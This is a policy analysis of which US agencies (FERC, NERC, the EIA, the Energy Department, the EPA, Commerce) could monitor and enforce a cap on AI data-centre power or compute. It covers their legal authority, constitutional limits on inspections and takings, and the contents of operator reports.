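FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity. It has engineers who understand large loads and investigators who can pursue fines, though it would probably need more staff with security clearances to enter data centres that do classified work. The larger difficulty is that data centres mostly buy retail power, which the states regulate.

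FERC has been careful about the boundary between federal and state authority. In June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to defend or revise their rules for large loads, including loads with their own generators. But it left retail service, siting and rates to the states (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders*, 2026).

PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and East, planned a registry in which utilities would list their largest customers. It also proposed rules under which new large users that had not arranged extra power could be the first to lose supply in an emergency. FERC allowed the registry, which opened on 12 October, but rejected the emergency rules because states should decide whom to cut off, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. Enforcing a cap would eventually mean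 ordering a data centre to use less power, and FERC has just rejected a much milder version of that. Congress would have to give FERC the authority explicitly.

FERC also supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit company that writes and enforces technical rules for the grid. NERC began to worry about data centres because large ones can react to a disturbance all at once. According to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* (2026), NERC's filings describe events in Virginia and Texas in which data centres sometimes made the instability worse.

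On 1 April 2026 NERC proposed to register data centres directly, as "computational load entities". The first draft covered loads of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kilovolts (kV) and contain more than 1 MW of IT load, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed "Computational Load Entity" Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). Registration would subject data centres to mandatory reliability standards and FERC enforcement, according to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*.

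While that draft was out for comment, NERC used a faster tool. On 4 May it issued a Level 3 alert, a rare and urgent call for specific steps. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026) says NERC's trustees had approved the alert in April. It went to utilities and other companies already on NERC's register. They had a week to acknowledge it and until 3 August to report what they were doing, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Data centres did not have to reply. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) also urges companies to follow a non-binding guideline on managing large loads.

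On 19 August NERC replaced its proposed category with two, computational load owner and computational load operator, and raised the size thresholds (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The split could help with colocation, since the company that owns a building and the one that runs it would each have duties, though tenants who only rent racks might have none. The resulting standards apply to loads of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

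If FERC approves them, the country will have its first federal register of large data centres that carries legal duties. That would be a good start for a cap, but 50 MW is a high threshold. On the assumptions used earlier, a 45 MW site with H100-class accelerators could pass 10^26 FLOP in about 108 days without having to register. A site of any size that generated all its own power and had no grid connection would not have to register either.

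NERC writes its rules to keep the grid stable, so they don't limit how much electricity anyone uses. But they may still lead to the installation of equipment useful for detecting AI training. The May alert covers instrumentation as well as modelling, and recorders for studying grid disturbances typically take dozens of readings a second. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed to spot training from a building's power draw needs only two readings a second.

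Two current bills would give FERC similar work because their sponsors care about who pays for the grid. BAAJA would have FERC write financial protections so that data centres above 20 MW bear more of the cost of serving them, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Representative Greg Landsman's No Harm Data Centers Act would give FERC "the sole authority" over retail rates for data centres above 50 MW, as Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026) reports. Landsman's bill is the more interesting precedent because it would take authority over retail rates from the states for this one group of customers.

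### The Energy Department and the EPA

The Sanders moratorium bill would give the Secretary of Energy the power to issue subpoenas and inspect sites. S. 2938 would require testing above 10^26 operations and put the Energy Department in charge. The department's national laboratories employ engineers who understand very large computers, and many of its staff hold clearances because of its nuclear weapons work.

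The Department of Energy would also be inspecting facilities like its own. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer at its Livermore laboratory, draws about 30 MW, enough to meet the moratorium bill's equipment test. The department has offered federal land to AI data centre developers too, so some of its officials might be recruiting the companies that others were supposed to restrain.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Energy Department share the work. The department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would oversee environmental data, the EIA would help with reporting, and FERC would use the results to plan the grid. This division makes sense for measuring AI's energy use, which is the proposal's purpose, but splitting a cheating investigation among five agencies would probably benefit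 the company under suspicion.

The EPA already inspects industrial sites and penalises polluters. Under the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act (H.R. 9183 in the House, S. 4727 in the Senate), AI data centres above 50 MW would report to the EPA every year. The EPA was chosen because the bill concerns pollution and resource use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), the House bill names no penalty amount and provides no new money, and the agency could impose a penalty only once a report was six months late. A 100-day training run would be long over before the EPA could penalise the data centre for failing to report.

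The EPA could help most with monitoring on-site generation, since it already regulates air pollution from gas turbines. At the example site, its records might help to establish the 40 MW from the turbines, but they would not cover the 60 MW from the grid.

Warner's bill, S. 5054, would require any data centre with a demand of at least 25 MW, whether or not it runs AI, to report to both the Energy Department and the EPA. Penalties would reach $50,000 a day for negligence and $100,000 a day for knowing violations, but King & Spalding found that the bill names no federal regulator to collect the penalties. States could choose to enforce it, but it is unclear who would do so where a state didn't.

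### Commerce, Homeland Security and a new department

Most proposals to regulate AI models would make the Commerce Department the regulator. Its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on advanced chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, tests AI models. Transformer reported in December that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a new regulator within the department. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only Commerce could stop a dangerous model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

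None of these offices reads electricity meters, so Commerce would be a weak choice to monitor a megawatt cap. It would be a plausible choice for a cap on the combined speed of a company's accelerators, because keeping an inventory of chips resembles the work its export agents already do.

The Commerce Department's independence is a harder problem, since a large part of its purpose is to promote American business. Its handling of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, has raised further doubts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia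 holdings associated with the family of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick influenced his decisions. Even if they find nothing improper, a cap regulator would have to deal with the same companies with much more money at stake.

Other sponsors prefer security agencies. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day, according to *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026). Because Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061) focuses mainly on national security, it would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models at least 21 days before release, and a board based at NIST would design the tests. Both agencies have staff with security clearances. But the authority these bills grant suits an emergency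 or a single model, and a cap on power use would mostly involve years of routine metering.

The superintelligence ban would instead create a cabinet department. It could hire specifically for this job and would start with no industry to promote. But it would have no inspectors at first, and it would compete for engineers with companies that can pay them far more. Congress could get the department running sooner by moving existing teams into it, as it did when it created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

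### Can Congress protect the regulator from the president?

For most of the past century, the standard way to protect an agency from political pressure was to make it an independent commission. Congress gave commissioners fixed terms and let the president remove them only for cause, such as neglect of duty. FERC's commissioners have this protection on paper.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that such protection is unconstitutional for heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) says the ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which these commissions relied. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* interprets the ruling as covering multi-member agencies with executive power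 generally. Inspecting and penalising companies counts as executive power under almost any definition, so a president who disliked the cap could dismiss the commissioners who enforced it.

The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026). Copying the Fed's structure probably wouldn't earn an AI commission the same treatment. In an order the year before, the Court had called the Fed a uniquely structured, quasi-private body and linked it to the early national banks, a history an AI commission would lack.

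A private regulator such as NERC is another possibility. The president doesn't appoint NERC's trustees, although FERC must approve their rules and the president can now replace FERC's members. Leading AI companies have proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that polices stockbrokers, according to King & Spalding. That would make the regulator somewhat more independent of the White House but less independent of the industry, which is probably worse overall for enforcing a cap.

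Congress might do better to give the regulator less discretion. It could fix penalties by formula, require the agency to publish each site's readings, and let states or courts act when the agency doesn't. A president could still obstruct these measures, but would have to do so publicly.

### Should one agency both collect and enforce?

The table compares the candidates as they stand, before any new law.

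| Agency | What it can see | Staff for the job | Power to punish | Main threat to independence | Proposals that choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Utility sales; site data from 2027 if its survey goes ahead | Statisticians, not inspectors | Little beyond penalties for not filing | Enforcement would undermine its confidentiality pledge | BAAJA, for sales data |
| Rest of Energy Department | No regular site readings | Laboratory engineers, many with clearances | None for a cap | Promotes AI and runs supercomputers | S. 4214; S. 2938; S. 5054, with EPA |
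| FERC and NERC | Large grid loads, through utilities; registration pending | Grid engineers and investigators; more clearances needed | Strong on the grid, weak over retail customers | President can dismiss commissioners | BAAJA, for costs; No Harm Data Centers Act |
| EPA | Pollution from on-site generators | Environmental inspectors | Strong on pollution, none on power use | President can dismiss its head | H.R. 9183; S. 4727; S. 5054, with Energy |
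| Commerce | Chip exports and AI models | Export agents and model testers | Strong on exports | Promotes American business | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts; Anthropic's draft |
| Homeland Security | No regular site readings | Cleared security staff | None for a cap | President can dismiss its head | July "kill switch" bill |
| New department | Whatever Congress grants | None yet | Whatever Congress grants | President can dismiss its head | Superintelligence ban |

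FERC is the best existing agency to enforce a megawatt cap, provided that Congress extends its authority to retail customers and off-grid sites. The EIA could then supply FERC with data or stay out of enforcement.

If one agency handled both monitoring and enforcement, operators would fill in one form, and the agency could notice a breach and act on it the same day. With separate agencies, a case can get lost in the handover, or each agency can assume the other is handling it. S. 5054 could have this problem, because two agencies would receive the reports and none is clearly in charge of federal penalties.

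Keeping the two collections separate gives FERC a second figure to compare with its own. Suppose that operators' returns to FERC implied an average national draw of 19,500 MW, just under a 20,000 MW cap, while the EIA's confidential survey implied 22,000 MW for the same sites. The EIA couldn't name any company, but FERC would have reason to investigate further. The comparison works only if companies that lie to FERC tell the EIA the truth, and a careful cheat would send both agencies the same false figure. It would more often detect misreporting by companies where engineers filled in one form and lawyers the other.

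FERC could openly collect metered power data for enforcement with very little loss of accuracy, because a utility's meter gives the same reading whether or not the customer trusts the government. But only the operator knows what share of that power goes to training, so an accurate figure depends on the operator's candour. Questions about such figures belong on the EIA's confidential form, at least until inspectors can check the answers.

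## What legal authority exists, and what would Congress have to add?

Federal agencies can already make a data centre report its electricity use, and a few can send someone to check the figures. None can hold a private data centre to a fixed limit unless Congress explicitly grants that power. The Constitution almost certainly allows Congress to do so, though companies with sites already running would have an arguable claim for compensation.

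### Demanding information

The broadest power to collect information is section 13 of the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which requires anyone engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the energy information that the government asks for. The Energy Information Administration (EIA) relies on it for its mandatory surveys. A site that draws 100 MW is a major consumer on any ordinary reading, so the EIA needs no new law to make its planned survey of data centres compulsory.

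Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, an agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more companies must first publish them, take comments for 60 days and then for another 30, and get approval from the White House budget office. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a months-long process. If an agency skips this process, companies can ignore the form without penalty. A 100-day training run that began the day the agency published its questions would have ten days left when the comment periods closed.

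In January 2024 the EIA tried a faster way to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose specialised computers it estimated used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. The budget office approved a mandatory survey under an emergency procedure, which the Act allows when the usual delay is reasonably likely to harm the public. The EIA argued that a rising bitcoin price would encourage more mining while winter weather strained the grid.

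Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, sued in a federal court in western Texas on 22 February. Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day because he found that the EIA had probably not justified the emergency. The government settled on 1 March, and the EIA agreed to drop the emergency survey, destroy any answers it had received and start again with an ordinary comment period.

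The order concerned only the shortcut, so the EIA kept its power to survey large electricity users. But two plaintiffs stopped a federal survey in eight days on procedural grounds, and the largest data centre companies could spend far more on a similar challenge.

Section 311 of the Federal Power Act directs FERC to investigate the generation, distribution and sale of electricity throughout the country, including by companies it doesn't otherwise regulate, as a basis for recommending legislation. FERC could use this power now to find out how many sites a cap would affect, but not to enforce a cap, because none exists.

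Section 114 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA demand records from anyone who runs a source of air pollution. Most large data centres qualify because they keep diesel generators for emergencies. The EPA could therefore require a log of how long a site's gas turbines ran and how much fuel they burned. To ask about electricity bought from the grid, it would have to explain how those purchases relate to its duties under the Act.

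Five senators and three representatives urged the EPA in 2023 to use section 114 of the Clean Air Act to require disclosures from crypto miners, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025 (S. 1475) would explicitly authorize the EPA and the EIA to collect annual electricity figures from data centres and crypto miners. That would be safer than relying on section 114, which Congress wrote to deal with air pollution.

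### The Defense Production Act and the 2024 reporting rule

All of these powers concern energy. The government came closest to requiring routine reports on compute itself in September 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule. Companies would have reported every quarter on any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. They would also have reported any computing cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second and very fast internal networking.

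The example site's 59,500 accelerators have a combined 16-bit peak of about 6×10^19 FLOP per second, which is below the cluster threshold, though their 8-bit peak would exceed it. The training threshold would cover the site more reliably, because the company would have had to report its plan for a 100-day run months before the run crossed 10^26 operations.

Commerce based the rule on section 705 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require reports and inspect records and premises to administer the Act. The department has long used this section to survey industries that the military depends on. Commerce could plausibly say that it needed to know what the AI industry could supply for national defence. A regulator would find it harder to justify collecting the same figures to enforce a civilian cap, because the statute is about military supply.

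The rule also depended on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. Section 705 of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. Anyone relying on it today would first have to show that a later extension keeps it in force. A cap needs reporting rules that stay in force when the president changes or Congress misses a renewal deadline.

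### Entering and inspecting

Several of these statutes also let officials enter a company's site. The 1974 Act allows inspections of business premises to verify energy figures, section 705 allows inspections of premises as well as records, and section 114 gives EPA staff a right of entry. If the company refuses entry, inspectors will usually need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court ruled for the owner.

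An administrative warrant is much easier to get than the kind police use to search a house. The agency doesn't need evidence that the company has broken the law. It only has to show the judge that it chose the site under a neutral plan, such as drawing 20 names a month from its list of 1,400. Inspectors can apply without telling the company. If they instead arrive without a warrant and are refused entry, the company has perhaps a day's notice, which is enough time to stop a training run and delete the logs but not to remove 59,500 accelerators.

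In a colocation data center, where tenants rent locked sections of the building, the operator can let inspectors into the corridors and electrical rooms but generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's equipment. The warrant would also have to name the tenants' sections, or the statute would have to require each tenant to agree to inspection before moving in.

Courts allow inspections without a warrant in "closely regulated" industries, on the theory that anyone who enters such a business expects close government oversight. *New York v. Burger* (1987), a junkyard case, sets three conditions. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary to enforce the rules, and the statute must limit the time, place and scope of inspections closely enough to substitute for a warrant.

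Data centres would not qualify today as a "closely regulated" industry, which the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court counted only four industries it had recognised as closely regulated: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It declined to add hotels, despite their long history of regulation, because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

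Congress might be able to create a fifth such industry. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld surprise inspections of mines, the Court remarked that a long history of regulation can't be essential, because a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could then never qualify. Supporters of a cap could use that argument if they fear catastrophe from AI, but not if they are worried about electricity bills, because raising bills doesn't make an industry dangerous. The statute's opening findings would therefore affect how inspectors could enter the buildings years later.

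I expect courts to be wary of adding to the list, so Congress would be taking an unnecessary risk if it wrote a statute that relied entirely on this exception.

A permanent meter raises a similar problem. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded households' electricity use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the readings was a search, because the pattern of use reveals what people do indoors. It found the search reasonable, partly because the city wanted the data to run its utility and not to prosecute anyone. A cap regulator, however, would read the meter to catch violations, and a meter that takes two readings a second could reveal when a company is training a model. Businesses have weaker privacy claims than households, so a court would probably accept this too, especially if Congress had authorised the readings and restricted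 how officials could use them.

### What the Federal Power Act leaves to the states

Federal agencies most clearly lack the power to impose a limit. The Congressional Research Service found no binding federal energy standards that apply explicitly to the operation of private data centres. The Energy Department does regulate the efficiency of computer-room air conditioners, but only when they leave the factory.

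The Federal Power Act leaves the regulation of retail electricity sales to the states, and most data centres are retail customers. In *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association* (2016), the Supreme Court let FERC set the terms on which grid operators pay customers to use less power at busy times, because this directly affects wholesale prices. But the Court repeated that FERC may not regulate retail sales, however much they affect the wholesale market. FERC can therefore help reward a data centre for using less power, but it can't simply order the data centre to do so.

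Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to move this line in October 2025. He directed FERC to consider rules for connecting loads above 20 MW to the transmission grid, according to FERC's *Docket No. RM26-4-000*. The Energy Department argued that FERC had jurisdiction over such connections, even though it had not historically exercised it. Mark Christie, a Republican former chairman of FERC, called the proposal "one of the biggest federal power grabs" of his 21-year career in regulation, as ENR's *Energy Sector Debates New US Rules* reports. The proposal was meant to connect data centres faster, but its legal theory could one day support a limit on them.

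FERC accepted much less authority than Wright had offered. In its June 2026 orders to the regional grid operators, it expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over connecting large loads, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026). In its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study a request to serve a large load, including which new lines the load would require. It said it did not yet need to settle the rest of the jurisdictional question.

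One commissioner, David LaCerte, suggested that this restraint might not last, saying that FERC would "not hesitate" to use its full authority over transmission if states forced it to.

The orders could still put useful equipment in place. White & Case report that large loads would need live telemetry and a remote disconnect switch, both paid for by the customer. Customers could also choose a flexible service that limits how much they draw from the grid, with controls to keep them under the limit. This is probably the closest thing to a megawatt cap in federal electricity regulation, but it is voluntary and applies only to power from the grid. If the example site agreed to a 60 MW limit, it could still use 100 MW by running its turbines. FERC's suggested definition of a large load also covers only new customers of at least 50 MW, so a site that already draws 100 MW would not count.

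FERC's 9 October decision rejecting PJM's emergency rules for new data centres is the clearest recent statement of the limits of its authority. The commissioners objected that parts of the plan placed duties directly on retail customers and appeared to "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed", as quoted in T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. A federal cap would do both at every large site, year-round.

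Grid operators can't readily refuse data centres either. In March FERC rejected a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which had asked it to rule that PJM may refuse large loads it can't serve reliably (RTO Insider, *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads*, 2026).

The grid operators filed their answers to the June orders on 16 November. PJM proposed to study new loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible loads and on who pays (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Interested parties have 30 days to respond, so FERC is unlikely to rule before the middle of December. The proposals cover how data centres connect to the grid and do not address how much computing they may do once connected.

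FERC has broader authority over reliability, because section 215 of the Federal Power Act covers all "users, owners and operators" of the high-voltage grid, which can include retail customers. FERC (2026) used that section in July to tell NERC to file reliability standards and registration rules for computing loads by 31 December. Section 215 also applies in Texas, whose grid is largely outside FERC's other powers. But it allows rules only for keeping the grid stable. If a company could show that its 100 MW site caused no instability, FERC would have no basis for ordering the site to cut its load to 50 MW.

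The government has more control in an emergency. When PJM ran short of power in October, an Energy Department order for 13 to 16 October directed which power plants had to run and allowed PJM to call on backup generators as a last resort. The department issues such orders under section 202(c) of the same Act. This power is temporary, and the department has used it mainly to keep supply up, so officials would struggle to justify a permanent cap on an industry under it.

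### Why an old statute probably won't do

A president without a majority in Congress might look for authority to impose a cap in existing law. The most promising statute is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In principle, these could include accelerators or electricity. But to control the general civilian market for a material, the president must find that it is scarce, that it is essential to defence and that the military can't meet its needs any other way without serious disruption. Those findings would support an order reserving chips for the Pentagon, but not one telling companies to leave their chips switched off because AI is dangerous.

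The Clean Air Act could limit a site indirectly, because its permits can restrict how many hours a gas turbine runs. At the example site, such a restriction might remove most of the 40 MW of on-site generation. The operator could then ask the utility for 40 MW more.

Either attempt would also run into the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. A phrase that could be stretched to cover the case isn't enough. The leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned a rule quite similar to a compute cap. The EPA had relied on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to set carbon limits that would have moved the country's electricity generation away from coal. The Supreme Court thought it implausible that Congress had given the agency that decision in such vague terms. It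 also gave weight to Congress having repeatedly considered such schemes and not passed them. A company fighting an improvised compute cap would make the same point about S. 4214.

In smaller disputes, too, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that 40-year practice, known as *Chevron* deference, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If the EPA and a data centre disagreed about whether section 114 covers electricity from the grid, a court would consider the EPA's interpretation but would not have to accept it.

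An agency would be unwise to build an enforcement system that depends on Justice Kagan's dissent in *West Virginia* becoming law, because the first injunction would leave the country without a cap and give companies a precedent in their favor. Kagan argued that Congress writes broad statutes so that agencies can deal with problems nobody foresaw, and AI is a fair example of such a problem.

Explicit authority makes a large difference. In 1979, during another oil shortage, President Carter ordered most commercial and public buildings to heat to no more than 65°F and cool to no less than 78°F. He acted under a 1975 energy law that provided for emergency conservation plans, and both chambers of Congress had approved this one beforehand.

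### Asking the states instead

The Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340) would ask states to consider a standard but leave the decision to them. This approach comes from the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which required state utility regulators to hold hearings on a list of federal standards and explain their decisions, but left them free to reject the standards. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld that arrangement in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982).

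This approach avoids much of the dispute over jurisdiction, because states already control retail service. They can put conditions on a utility's contract with a data centre or decide who loses power first. After the October decision, FERC commissioner David Rosner said that data centres without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers, but that state regulators must write the rules, according to Fox 32 Chicago.

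Voluntary state standards would be a poor way to run a national cap, though. If Virginia adopted a limit and Texas declined, developers would build in Texas, and the state limits would not reliably add up to 20,000 MW. Congress also could not order state regulators to enforce a federal limit, because the Supreme Court has held since the 1990s that the federal government may not conscript state officials to run its programmes. Congress can regulate the data centres and utilities itself, or offer the states money to cooperate.

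Any federal limit would still produce disputes over jurisdiction. Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, expects that states and FERC will both claim authority over data centres in some cases and that courts will have to decide (Davidson 2026, *Some lawmakers want to rein in data centers. It's not that simple*). Congress could prevent some of these disputes by specifying who decides what, but it couldn't foresee all of them.

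### Can Congress regulate a site with its own power plant?

Congress may regulate commerce among the states, and a data centre that sells AI services across the country is plainly engaged in it. A developer that generates its own electricity, never connects to the grid, and trains models only for its own use is a harder case, because it could argue that nothing it does is interstate commerce.

The Supreme Court rejected nearly the same argument in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). To support wheat prices, the government set a national quota and divided it among farms. Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, had an allotment of 11.1 acres but planted 23, largely to feed his livestock and family. The Court upheld his penalty for the excess because home-grown wheat replaces wheat a farmer would otherwise buy, and many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. Self-generated electricity likewise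 replaces purchases from the grid, and a privately used model replaces purchases of AI services.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court applied this reasoning to home-grown medical marijuana. In *FERC v. Mississippi*, the Court remarked that it was hard to imagine a more basic element of interstate commerce than electricity.

A challenge based on the commerce power would very likely fail, even for the off-grid site. Opponents would probably cite *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), in which five justices concluded that the commerce power doesn't let Congress force people to buy health insurance. But that law compelled people to enter a market, while a cap would limit what companies are already doing.

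### Would owners have to be paid?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and a rule can sometimes count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. If a cap forced the example site to cut from 100 MW to 50 MW, and the building and chips had cost $30 million per megawatt, the owner would have $1.5 billion of idle equipment and a reason to sue.

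Courts would probably apply the test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), which weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. The loss would be serious but perhaps less than half the site's value, because a national cap would make the remaining 50 MW scarcer and so more valuable. Owners rarely win on such losses. In 1993 the Supreme Court cited with approval two older cases in which owners received nothing after losing about 75% and more than 90% of their property's value.

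A company's expectations would depend on when it began construction. One that built in 2022 had no reason to foresee a cap, while one that broke ground after Senator Sanders introduced the moratorium in March 2026 had at least some warning. The cap would look like ordinary regulation, since it would restrict a whole industry without transferring anyone's property to the government.

Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a regulation that destroys all economic use of land usually requires compensation. A freeze on data center construction rarely goes that far, because the owner can still build something else, such as a warehouse. The Supreme Court also held in 2002 that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. The Sanders bill has no end date, so it would be somewhat more vulnerable to a takings claim.

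Chips are different because the Court said in *Lucas* that owners of commercial goods should expect new rules that might make those goods worthless. An owner could try to sell idle chips, but they would sell for little if every other company had to switch some off in the same month and the law also restricted exports.

If owners won a takings claim, the government would have to pay them, but the cap would generally stay in force. The total could still be large enough to worry Congress. If a national limit idled 5,000 MW, the stranded equipment would have cost $150 billion on the same assumption. Congress could lower the risk by phasing in the limit over several years and letting owners sell allowances they can't use. In *Penn Central*, the owner's ability to transfer its lost building rights to other sites helped the city's case.

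Some smaller takings problems are easy to solve. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that a law requiring landlords to accept a cable company's box on their roofs was a taking, because the company permanently occupied part of the building. It distinguished this from rules that make landlords install their own smoke detectors. Congress should therefore require operators to buy and own the meters, to the agency's specification. Inspections should also be safe from takings claims, since a 2021 ruling against compulsory access for union organisers made an exception for reasonable inspections tied to a permit.

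In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government could owe compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. If Congress wants each site's power use to be public, it should therefore say so before anyone files a report.

### The clauses a statute would need

A workable statute would contain at least the following:

1. A definition of what the cap counts, which sites it covers and where the meter goes. For a limit on power, this would include electricity generated on site.
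2. The limit itself, or a formula for setting it. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that Congress may leave such details to an agency if it provides a clear guiding principle. An instruction to set "an appropriate limit" would invite a challenge.
3. A grant of authority to a named agency to limit use by retail customers, off-grid sites and sites in Texas, despite the restrictions in the Federal Power Act. This is the clause that the major questions doctrine makes indispensable.
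4. A duty on operators, tenants and utilities to report, with an exemption from the Paperwork Reduction Act. The clause should override non-disclosure agreements and state that officials may use the answers for enforcement, so that nobody files under a pledge of statistical confidentiality.
5. A right to inspect by consent or warrant, and without a warrant as far as the Constitution allows. Operators and tenants would agree to inspections as a condition of receiving an allowance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already requires the owners of nuclear plants to provide office space for its resident inspectors.
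6. A power to order a site back under its limit within hours, and to have the utility disconnect it if it refuses, with a prompt hearing afterwards.
7. A statement that allowances are not property. Congress used this wording in 1990 for sulphur dioxide allowances, so that it could later reduce them without paying their holders.
8. A phase-in period for existing sites, and perhaps a fund for owners who suffer extreme losses.
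9. A rule on state law. The simplest version would let states set tighter limits and would give state regulators no compulsory duties.
10. A list of who is liable for a breach and what they would pay, drafted with the possibility in mind that companies can demand a jury trial before paying a fine.
11. A single court for challenges to the rules, with a short deadline for filing them. The Clean Air Act sends challenges to national rules to the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days. Without such a clause, a company could choose a sympathetic district court, as the crypto miners were free to do.
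12. Permanent authority and a source of money, such as a fee on allowances, so that enforcement doesn't lapse when Congress misses a renewal date.

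## What would operators have to report, and how well has self-reporting worked?

To enforce a cap, a regulator would need regular reports on each site's electricity use, its accelerators and the companies that use them. No existing or proposed American scheme collects all of that. Companies have also tended not to file such reports when failing to do so had few consequences. Only nine of 50 data centres answered an early federal survey, and about a third of the European sites thought to be covered by a mandatory scheme filed in its first round.

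### What a usable report would contain

| Field | What the operator would enter | What it helps to check | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and owners | Address, owner, operator and their parent companies | Whether one company's sites together exceed its limit | Once, then after any change |
| Grid connection | The most power the utility has agreed to supply, in MW | Whether the site could draw more than it reports | Once, then after any change |
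| Power draw | Average and peak MW from the grid in each hour | Whether the site stayed under its limit | Hourly readings, sent monthly |
| On-site generation | Hourly output, fuel burned, and battery charging | Power that the utility's meter misses | Hourly readings, sent monthly |
| IT load | Hourly MW reaching the computers | Whether the PUE is plausible, and how much computing the site could do | Hourly readings, sent monthly |
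| Accelerators | Number of each model, and who owns them | Whether the equipment explains the IT load | Quarterly, and after large deliveries |
| Tenants | Name and IT load of each tenant above 1 MW | Whose limit the power counts toward | Monthly |
| Planned additions | New buildings, connections and chip orders for the next year | Whether the site is about to outgrow its limit | Twice a year |

The operator of the 100 MW site would report 60 MW from the grid and 40 MW from its turbines. With a PUE of 1.2, about 83 MW would reach the computers, enough for 59,500 accelerators at 1.4 kW each. If the operator declared only 40,000 accelerators, those would use 56 MW, and the operator would have to explain the other 27 MW. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a tenant running a web-hosting business, which should appear in the tenant field.

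The accelerator count has to be broken down by model, because an operator that reported only a total could replace each H100 with a chip two and a half times as fast and file the same number. The operator of a colocation site may not know which chips its tenants have installed, so any tenant above 1 MW (roughly 700 accelerators) should file its own inventory under the site's identification number.

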